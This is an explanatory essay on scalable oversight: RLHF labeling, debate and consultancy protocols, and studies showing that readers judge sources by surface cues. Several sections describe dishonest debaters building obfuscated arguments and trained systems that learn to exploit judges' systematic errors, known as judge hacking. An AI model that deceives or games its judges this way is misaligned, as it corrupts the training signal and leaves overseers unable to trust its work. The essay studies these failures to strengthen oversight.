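# Can scalable oversight rely on human judges who ignore where claims come from?

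## What RLHF and debate ask of a human judge

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the person chooses. Suppose a parent asks whether a nine-year-old with chickenpox can take aspirin for the fever. One answer is short and plain. It says no, because aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in a child with a viral infection, and adds that a pharmacist can suggest something safer. The other answer fills five tidy paragraphs, calculates a dose from the child's weight and cites six medical papers. This second answer is wrong, and the papers it cites, though real, studied adults.

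A *judge* is the person, or sometimes the model, whose verdict serves as an evaluation or a training signal. A judge can get this comparison right by already knowing about Reye's syndrome, by opening one of the six papers, or by noticing, without opening any of them, that the dose calculation treats a child as a small adult. A judge who relies on the headings and the row of references picks the wrong answer. Studies of online reading give some reason to expect judges to do this, since they find that many readers seldom check who made a page or what it is based on.

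The difficulty grows as AI systems take on work that their supervisors could not do themselves. *Scalable oversight* means methods intended to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the aim as using AI's growing abilities to help people give accurate training signals to systems more capable than themselves. Proposed methods include AI critics that point out flaws, schemes that split a hard task into easier ones, and debates between AI systems. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that for now all oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

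### From a preference to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. After some initial training on answers written by people, it goes like this:

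1. The model writes several answers to one prompt. OpenAI's labelers saw between four and nine at a time.
2. A labeler ranks them. Every pair in the ranking yields a *preference label*, a record of which of two answers is better, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 labels.
3. Engineers train a *reward model* on the labels. This second model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
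4. The *policy*, which is the model in training, writes answers to new prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores.

In the third step, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. In the fourth step, Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from the model it started as, to limit how much the policy changes to raise the score.

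The reward model's input is only the prompt and the answer, so it does not include the six papers on aspirin. Its scores can reflect what those papers contain only through the labels or through what the underlying model had already learned. No person looks at most of what the policy writes in step four. Ouyang and colleagues ran that step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Even within this one project, labelers got different instructions about truth. For the labels that trained the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first, ahead of truthfulness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers that a truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. A much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one, but not in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice. Under that rule, the aspirin dose should lose. At Anthropic,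 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response and mostly let them decide what those words meant. They thought that techniques other than pure human feedback might do more for honesty.

Developers can do without a human judge where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and competitive programming. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that human feedback still has a role where nobody can easily verify a response. A judge also has the least evidence to go on in those cases.

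A judge's blind spot does more harm in training than in a one-off rating. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why for AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval optimises their work to look correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, if labelers like to see references but never open them, training favours including references whether or not they are relevant.

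### Debate and consultancy

*Debate* gives the judge an ally, though not one to be trusted. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game:

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
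5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

Debate rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Some versions of debate have formal guarantees under certain assumptions about the judge, but whether the claim holds for people is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said. Debate asks the judge to recognise an error that one agent points out, instead of finding it alone. In the aspirin case, one agent recommends the dose and cites the papers. Its opponent replies that the papers studied adults and shows the sentence that gives the patients' ages. The judge needs no medical training and need not have thought of opening a paper, but still has to read that sentence, see that it undercuts the recommendation, and hold to that conclusion when the first agent gives a fluent reply.

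In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds, then decides whether to accept the answer. Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF in which human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A consultant arguing for aspirin will not mention that the patients were adults, so the judge has to think to ask.

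### What it means to know where a claim comes from

*Provenance* is where a claim comes from: who makes it, which source it rests on, and how someone reached it. In the polished aspirin answer, the speaker is a language model, the source is six papers about adults, and the reasoning is a calculation that scales an adult dose down by weight. A judge may fail to ask who is speaking, check whether a cited source supports the claim, or follow the reasoning. These failures can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

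A *surface cue* is a feature that can change without affecting correctness, such as length, fluency, a confident tone or formatting. The number of citations is also a surface cue, because anyone can add more. *Citation support*, meaning whether a cited page backs the claim it is attached to, is part of provenance, and a judge can check it only by reading the page.

A judge can ignore who is speaking and still judge well. Irving and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where a novice who can't assess a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and say who won. The novice doesn't need to know the players' names to do this. Who is speaking matters more when the judge can check neither the source nor the steps, which is why patients care whether the person advising them is a doctor.

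RLHF and debate do not rely on judges to weigh who is speaking. Ouyang and colleagues' labeling screen presents "Output A", with no model name. Wang and colleagues paired answers from two of 17 models each time, but their annotators chose between "Response 1" and "Response 2". Hiding the author helps because a label based on a famous name would teach the reward model little about the answer. Debate goes further and treats both speakers as untrustworthy. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the debaters as having no motive to tell the truth other than the judge's verdict.

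Some person or tool has to test a claim's sources and reasoning, or the verdict can reflect only surface cues and what the judge already believed. Labelling projects differ a great deal in who does this. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) told crowd workers not to check facts against outside sources at all, though this was a study of human preferences rather than a production pipeline. More recent projects tend to allow it. Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches but banned AI tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another preference-data project, let annotators use search engines and leading AI models under strict guidelines, and had AI models check many of the factual comparisons in bulk beforehand.

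Judges who are allowed to check claims may not have time to do so. The 29 professional annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, could use any tool they liked, but each ranked about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day. That left about twelve minutes per set to read the answers, rank them and look up whatever seemed doubtful. In that time, an annotator could open one of the six aspirin papers, but probably not all of them.

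In debate the opponent does most of the looking up, but the exchange still has to end in something the judge can verify. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. Arguing won't help if nobody shows the coin. In their informal debates between human experts, each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, which had to be genuine, and could lie in every other statement. Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and judges a tool that confirms whether a quoted passage occurs in the source article. Such a tool catches invented quotations, but it would pass a true sentence from one of the adult trials, and the judge would have to notice that the sentence does not apply to a child.

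In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural science to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the context. This problem would arise before a judge checks any claim. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, whereas the aspirin question has a right answer. But a labeler who has no view on aspirin and must still choose a response is in much the same position.

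### Open questions about human judges

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, left open whether people could judge it well enough. They titled one section of their paper "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" They were worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits one's prior beliefs rather than by whether it is valid. They also worried that some judges could not follow the argument at all. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

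Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, turned these worries into a research programme. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who follows arguments and changes their mind when corrected would, with an honest debater's help, reach answers they could not have found alone. A judge who accepts misleading evidence for what they already think would end up worse off, because debaters would win by supplying it. If so, there may be a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They called this an intuition, and did not know which side of the threshold people are on or whether that changes from one question to the next.

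In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Irving and Askell listed seven questions that they thought only experiments with people could answer. How well does a randomly chosen, untrained person judge a debate? Can researchers identify good judges, ideally without knowing the right answers? Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another? Can people learn to judge better? Do they judge some kinds of question better than others? Would it help to restrict how debaters argue, for instance to calm factual statements? Do groups judge better than individuals?

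For groups of judges, they cited Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote can be either more or less accurate than the individual judges. If each judge independently picks the right answer 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 32% and 2%. A *systematic error*, one that leans the same way across judges, therefore survives averaging and may even get worse. Quality control can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five verdicts on each comparison and kept the three that agreed most closely. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but if four of five annotators like the polished aspirin answer and the fifth has looked up a paper and disagrees, it removes the fifth verdict.

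Irving also co-wrote the 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, which still left the matter open. Bowkis and colleagues write that current oversight protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask, but that experts are likely to still disagree on some subtasks of hard questions.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each supports different conclusions. We can use theory to work out how reliable a judge would have to be for a scheme to work, but not whether people are that reliable. Reading studies record how people judge real web pages, although those judgments aren't used to train AI. Votes on AI answers are plentiful and show which surface cues go along with winning, but many of the questions have no agreed answer, so it can be hard to tell whether voters like long replies or fail to spot wrong ones. Controlled experiments avoid this problem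 by using questions with known answers, usually on small and rather artificial tasks, and the same design can test whether a remedy helps. Only training runs can show whether a system learns to exploit an error that its judges share. Many of these experiments use an AI judge in place of a person, as Kenton and colleagues did to save money and time, so a further study is needed to find out whether people make the same mistakes.

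## What the theory needs from the judge

### Why more raters do not cancel a shared bias

The formula that turns two scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. It makes no distinction between liking an answer because it is true and liking it because it looks good. To see what follows from that, split the score into two parts:

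P(A preferred) = σ(a·Δcorrectness + b·Δpolish)

σ is that same formula, which turns the sum in brackets into a probability. Δcorrectness is how much more correct answer A is than answer B, and Δpolish is how much more polished it is, where polish stands for all the surface cues together. The weights a and b set how much each difference sways a rater.

In an example with invented weights of a = 1 and b = 1.5, A is correct and plain while B is wrong and polished, like the two aspirin answers. A leads by 1 in correctness and trails by 1 in polish. The sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the correct answer wins about 38% of votes. If 101 independent raters all have these weights, a majority picks the correct answer less than 1% of the time.

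| Which answer is polished | One rater picks the correct answer | A majority of 101 picks it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 92% of the time | almost always |
| Both or neither | 73% of the time | almost always |
| The wrong one | 38% of the time | less than 1% of the time |

Raters still err 27% of the time when the two answers are equally polished, but those errors are random, so a large panel outvotes them. If only the wrong answer is polished, the errors tend to go in the same direction and accumulate across the panel instead of canceling out.

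Pooling votes can even lower overall accuracy. In a project where exactly one answer in each pair is polished, and the polished answer is correct half the time, a single rater might be right on 65% of pairs, which would look acceptable in a quality report. A majority vote of 101 such raters would be right on only about 50%, because it would pick the polished answer in nearly every pair. The single rater does better only because random error sometimes leads them to the correct answer when the polished one is wrong.

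Pooling can work even with biased raters, as long as a is larger than b. Checking provenance is one way to raise a. If opening the cited papers doubled a to 2, the plain correct answer would win 62% of votes, and a majority of 101 raters would pick it more than 99% of the time.

A reward model trained on the original votes has the same problem. It scores the plain correct answer half a point below the polished wrong one, and ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. An answer that is both correct and polished still scores highest, so training pushes the policy towards the truth when the policy can find it. When it can't, it can still gain 1.5 points by polishing a wrong answer.

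Real raters don't all share the same weights, and giving polish some weight can be reasonable. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes as one of its starting points that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone, confidence and crispness. It leaves open whether AI systems give off comparable signals, and whether counting confident raters' judgments more heavily would improve training. In the two-weight model, counting them more heavily would help if the raters misled by polish tend to be unsure of themselves, and do harm if polish makes those raters more confident.

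Bias is also only one of the limits on human supervision. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work that takes expertise.

### Narrowing a dispute to one small question

Debate is meant to help the judge by narrowing the question. The debaters pick out one small part of an answer by disagreeing about it, and the judge rules on that part instead of the whole answer.

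Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true figure. Checking this by hand would be tedious. Her opponent, Bob, makes her state separate counts for the lower and upper half of the range, and the judge confirms that the two add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the range has shrunk to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Bob can find the error wherever Alice hides it, provided he can work out the true count for every range.

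The general version replaces the person with an algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debate and returns yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win if the following statement is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge, H, says yes at the end whatever Bob says. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, H can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. With a polynomial number of turns, H can settle the problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one example.

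Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge, H, is an algorithm, which is not subject to fatigue or favoritism. Their case for human judges had to rest on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim holds in the prime-counting game because the false total forces a false count at every later stage, and Bob always knows which count is false.

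Ordinary disputes can narrow in a similar way. Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its lead water pipes. Alice argues that it needn't, because the town's chemical treatment has made the water safe. Bob answers that the treatment has failed in some homes, according to the town's own test report. Alice insists that every sample in the report was under the legal limit. Bob then shows the judge one row of the report, where the reading is above the limit printed at the top of the table. The judge started with a question about chemistry, plumbing and money, and now has to check whether the report contains what Alice says it does.

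The row has to be genuine, just as the coin in the earlier example has to be shown. Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, and its design met this condition. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The judge also has to read the row. Both debaters cited the same report, so a judge who counts a citation as support without checking it has no reason to prefer Bob. Continuing the debate won't necessarily fix that. In the 2018 design, a debate ends when one side resigns because it believes no further statement could change the judge's mind. The dishonest side resigns if the judge is accurate, but if the judge has settled on a wrong answer and won't look at the table, the honest side can't say anything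 to change the judge's mind.

A correct answer to the small question may not settle the large one. In trials with human debaters, researchers found that a dishonest debater could leave a misleading impression while making only true claims. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a report on those trials, describes the researchers' remedy, which was to let the debaters also argue about which answer looks better given everything established so far in the round. For the water pipes, that would mean arguing about whether one bad reading justifies digging up the streets. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debate can reach the correct verdict while a debater chooses and frames true evidence to serve some other purpose.

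### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The main finding of those trials was a problem the researchers could not solve. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. The debaters disagree about whether it has prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks some number X, then says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of those claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this size.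 The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake, though it is hard to say where.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that checking the proof is not. They worried more about the physics questions in their trials, because for every one they studied, it seemed possible to construct a false argument that looked like an honest one. In their recipe, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats this with other sub-claims. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand, so the debater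 has almost certainly said something false, but needn't know what.

The judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. The argument is long, one debater says it is sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in a dishonest one.

Long arguments also demand very precise judgments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is 90%. The judge would have to tell 99% from 99.9% repeatedly. Barnes and Christiano found that their judges often needed to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win, and thought this was probably asking too much.

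A judge could check every citation against its claim and still be unable to say whether the whole argument holds, so this problem doesn't come from neglecting sources. The 2018 theorem avoids it by giving the honest debater unlimited computing power, which would be enough to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if a search could be expected to find a flaw if there were one. This means the argument must be either short enough to go through or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

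*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) turns the second possibility into a protocol. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Her trick depended on neither debater knowing where the flaw was. That no longer helps her, because if she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is, she can't reliably pick out a bad estimate.

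The guarantee holds only for claims with a stable decomposition, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims make little difference to the probability of the main claim. The chain of 100 steps is not stable, since lowering the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99% takes the conclusion from very likely to unlikely. UK AISI concedes that researchers may be unable to prove that a given protocol is stable, and wants experiments that slightly change what people see and measure how much the outcome changes.

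The guarantee is also an average over many questions, with debaters who maximise their expected wins being honest on all but a small fraction of them. In the proof, human judgment is an *oracle*, a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult. The protocol therefore fixes a weakness in the debaters but assumes that the person's answers are accurate.

### How few human answers are enough

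Human time is scarce, and theorists have recently studied how little of it a debate needs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out an entire computation, including the result of every step, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. For a computation with m steps, this takes at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

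They prove that a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems that efficient debates can decide at all. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra advice allowed for each input length. For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely reduces the number of bits needed.

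The small number of bits depends on a judge who never errs. In the million-step example, 20 of the 23 bits only identify which step to check. The judge then checks that single step, and the result decides the verdict on the whole computation. Random errors are easy to correct: if one judge in 20 misreads the step, a majority of three independent judges misreads it about one time in 140. Adding judges doesn't help when people reliably misunderstand a certain kind of step, and the debaters decide which step the judge sees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open how the count changes when the debaters have limits, or when some steps call for a judgment about human values.

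*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that comes closer to the way people use sources. In its example, an AI system, again called Alice, has done a piece of social science and must defend one of its assumptions. She and Bob agree that the assumption stands if a majority of the published papers support it. Each sub-claim is then that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

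Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If the assumption is unsupported, at most half of them do, so she has falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list. If Bob checks one paper drawn at random from the list, he has a one in four chance of exposing her. With ten such draws, his chance is about 94%. He doesn't need to know where the false entries are, so an obfuscated argument doesn't protect her.

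Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her. A single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors. If he shows that it is, Alice loses, whether or not her list is accurate. Li and colleagues consider this rule natural because they think people should distrust any argument that rests on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them changed.

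The chance of one in four is a special case of a general bound. The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, measures how easily changes to the sub-claims could flip the conclusion, and in the two-thirds case it is 4. If the debate goes down through d levels of sub-claims before a person judges the last one, each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Exposure becomes nearly certain if the debate is repeated a number of times proportional to ρ^d times a logarithmic factor. With three levels and ρ = 4, ρ^d is 64, while a full tree with 99 papers at each branching has about 970,000 endpoints.

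Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate and gives stronger guarantees. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does, and this holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier result held on average. They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs a number of queries at least proportional to ρ^d on the same problem. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this bound leaves little room to reduce the number of queries further.

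In this example, the judge mostly has to decide whether a cited paper supports a claim, and the proof treats the judge's answer as final. If the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the unsupportive papers at random, Bob's chance of exposing Alice on each draw falls from 25% to 10%. He can make up for this with more draws, needing about 28 to do what ten did before. But if the judge always accepts one kind of unsupportive paper, such as a study of adults in an argument about children, Alice can take all her false entries from that kind, and Bob will never catch her. The sensitivity rule gives some protection if such mistakes are rare, because a two-thirds majority is still a majority when nearly a sixth of all the papers have been wrongly counted as supportive.

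### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Theorists have begun to include human error in their assumptions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. It then lets Bob overrule the human answer on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If Alice can still win, her conclusion doesn't depend on any set of human answers that small, including the wrong ones. With debaters of unlimited ability, she can win exactly when some argument for her side survives that many errors.

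The weak point, which the post itself raises, is the choice of questions over which to measure ε. Suppose people are right 99% of the time about whether an ordinary web page supports an ordinary claim. Trained debaters have no reason to stick to ordinary pages and claims, and they might reduce every dispute to a question from the other 1%. The judge would then be wrong in debate after debate, even though the 99% figure hadn't changed. A low error rate on the questions people normally meet is therefore not enough to make the protocol safe. This also limits what reading studies can show about debate, because they measure accuracy on pages that nobody chose to mislead that particular reader.

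Developers can find out which questions their debaters arrive at by running the debates, but they would still have to estimate how often people get those questions wrong. One commenter on the post asked how anyone could do that when there are no correct answers to compare with. The respondent suggested that teams with more expertise and more time could give better answers on a sample of questions. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks and then lower it a little, though the respondent admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

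*Judge hacking* happens when a trained system learns to exploit a judge's systematic errors. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made the theoretical case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), and researchers have since observed it in training. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that juries could reduce the risk if the jurors are diverse, and predict that a majority vote will preserve any error that most jurors share.

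The two-weight model shows why diversity would matter. Suppose half of a 101-member jury favours polish as before, with b = 1.5, and the other half distrusts it just as strongly, with b = −1.5. When the plain answer is correct, a juror who favours polish picks it 38% of the time and a juror who distrusts polish picks it 92%. When the polished answer is correct, the figures swap. The majority is almost always right in both cases. Most of these jurors are individually no better than the 101 raters who failed, but the two groups err in opposite directions, so their biases cancel.

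Nobody yet knows how to assemble such a jury on purpose. Carro and colleagues have begun to run experiments on four questions that Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open: whether jurors' confidence is calibrated well enough to count in the vote, how diverse a jury has to be, whether jurors should talk to each other before voting, and whether people and AI systems should serve on the same jury.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial that a jury be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer it to, and not only on average. Jurors who respond differently to polish may still all trust any paper whose title matches the claim. Training would then reward whichever debater cited such papers.

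## How readers judge online sources

### Two articles about bullying

Education researchers have studied for years how people decide which web pages to trust. Their results give a first idea of what a juror might do with a paper whose title matches the claim. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 historians, 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates and 10 professional fact checkers as they judged live websites and thought aloud. Historians evaluate sources for a living, though mostly printed ones, and the students had been admitted to one of the most selective universities in the United States.

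In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare two articles on school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College has perhaps 200 to 500 members, one full-time employee and no journal. Its article has an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name under the title. The article advises schools not to identify any pupils as particularly at risk of bullying, and the College's history suggests that this advice is mainly about gay pupils.

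One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's article before searching for the organisation's name. On Wikipedia he read that the group had formed in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. He returned to the article more than a minute later and stopped at a phrase he had skimmed the first time, that no group should be singled out. He now took the phrase as a coded reference to the children most likely to be bullied, including gay pupils, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

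*Lateral reading* means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it and its author. The name comes from the row of browser tabs this opens. Most of the students and historians read vertically instead, staying on the site and judging it by its layout, tone, credentials and references.

Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for a specific and correct description of an organisation, one for a vague or undecided answer and none for a wrong one. The last row of the table comes from a second task, about minimumwage.com. That site describes itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both the site and the institute.

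| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the PR firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

All ten fact checkers called the Academy more reliable. Five historians would not choose between the Academy and the College. Of the 25 students, 15 chose the College and five chose the Academy, so a majority vote of the students would have favored the College, the splinter group. The two-weight model predicts this result when most raters rely on the same misleading cue.

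The students gave the logo's font, the bullet points, the lack of advertisements and the .org address as reasons for their choices. One of them took the address as a possible sign of government money. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references. One said they were all to professional journals, which reinforced her trust in the site. In fact, four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group, which she would have seen if she had read to the end of the list, even without opening any links.

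These scores mostly measure what participants found out about who was speaking, not whether they ended up with true beliefs about bullying or wages. A third task, in which participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California, shows the difference. The students were the fastest to name the right man, taking 1 minute 42 seconds on average against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact checkers. But they scored only 2.3 points out of 4 on average, against 3.6 for the fact checkers, because the scale rewarded finding the name in an established news source and confirming it elsewhere. One student took the name from a campaign site that a teachers' union had set up, and moved on. He was right, but a judge who works this way relies on the first source being honest, which nobody can assume about a debater.

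Two of the groups had only ten people each, so the exact gaps between groups mean little. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a larger sample or other websites might have given different results, and two of the historians read much as the fact checkers did. The bullying and minimum-wage tasks also used sites that look more neutral than they are, which makes appearance a worse guide than it would be on an average page.

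### A national test of high-school students

For *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave six tasks and a live internet connection to 3,446 US high-school students, selected to match the country's high-school population. In one task, about a website that promises factual reports on climate science, 96% of the students never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on the homepage of *Slate* magazine, even though the advertisements were labeled "Sponsored Content".

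Another task showed students an anonymous Facebook video of people stuffing ballot boxes, supposedly in the 2016 Democratic primaries but actually in Russia. According to the Stanford History Education Group's *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, the executive summary of the same survey, 52% of students thought the video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. Only three of more than 3,000 students traced it to its source, although a quick search brings up several articles that expose it. Nine in ten students got no credit on four of the six tasks.

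The students relied on a site's appearance, its domain name, its own About page and the quantity of information on it instead of looking into who was behind it. Scores varied with school grades, family background and race. Breakstone told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that the students "did what they've been taught to do", and some teaching materials do recommend these cues. Anyone can buy a .org address, but Andrews (2022) notes in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that many digital literacy guides, including some on college library websites, describe one as a mark of credibility.

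An AI answer has no domain name or About page. Its layout and the amount of information it contains can still impress a judge, and the model controls both.

### What training changes

If schools taught readers some of these habits, different lessons might replace them. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested this in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* with about 500 students in the six high schools of an urban Midwestern district. They randomly assigned students in groups, not individually. Half the students had six 50-minute lessons in their government course, and the others had the usual curriculum.

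In one lesson, the teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation's website by its looks. It has a .com address, a plain design and bright red donation buttons, so students may well mark it down. The teacher then searches for the organisation and learns that it is a well-respected charity, which independent evaluators rate as highly cost-effective. The example shows that surface cues can also mislead people into rejecting a good source.

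Andrews reports that by the end of term, the students who had the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but they still earned only half the available points.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 college students who received a fact-checking curriculum with 94 who took the same civics course without it, taught by the same four instructors. Afterwards each student judged four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. Some of the items were accurate, so rejecting everything would not have worked. The trained students both read laterally and reached the right verdict on an average of 1.07 items out of four, against 0.03 for the others. The odds of doing both on any one item were about 36 times higher for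 trained students (95% confidence interval 7 to 185). This ratio is large and imprecise because the untrained students almost never did both.

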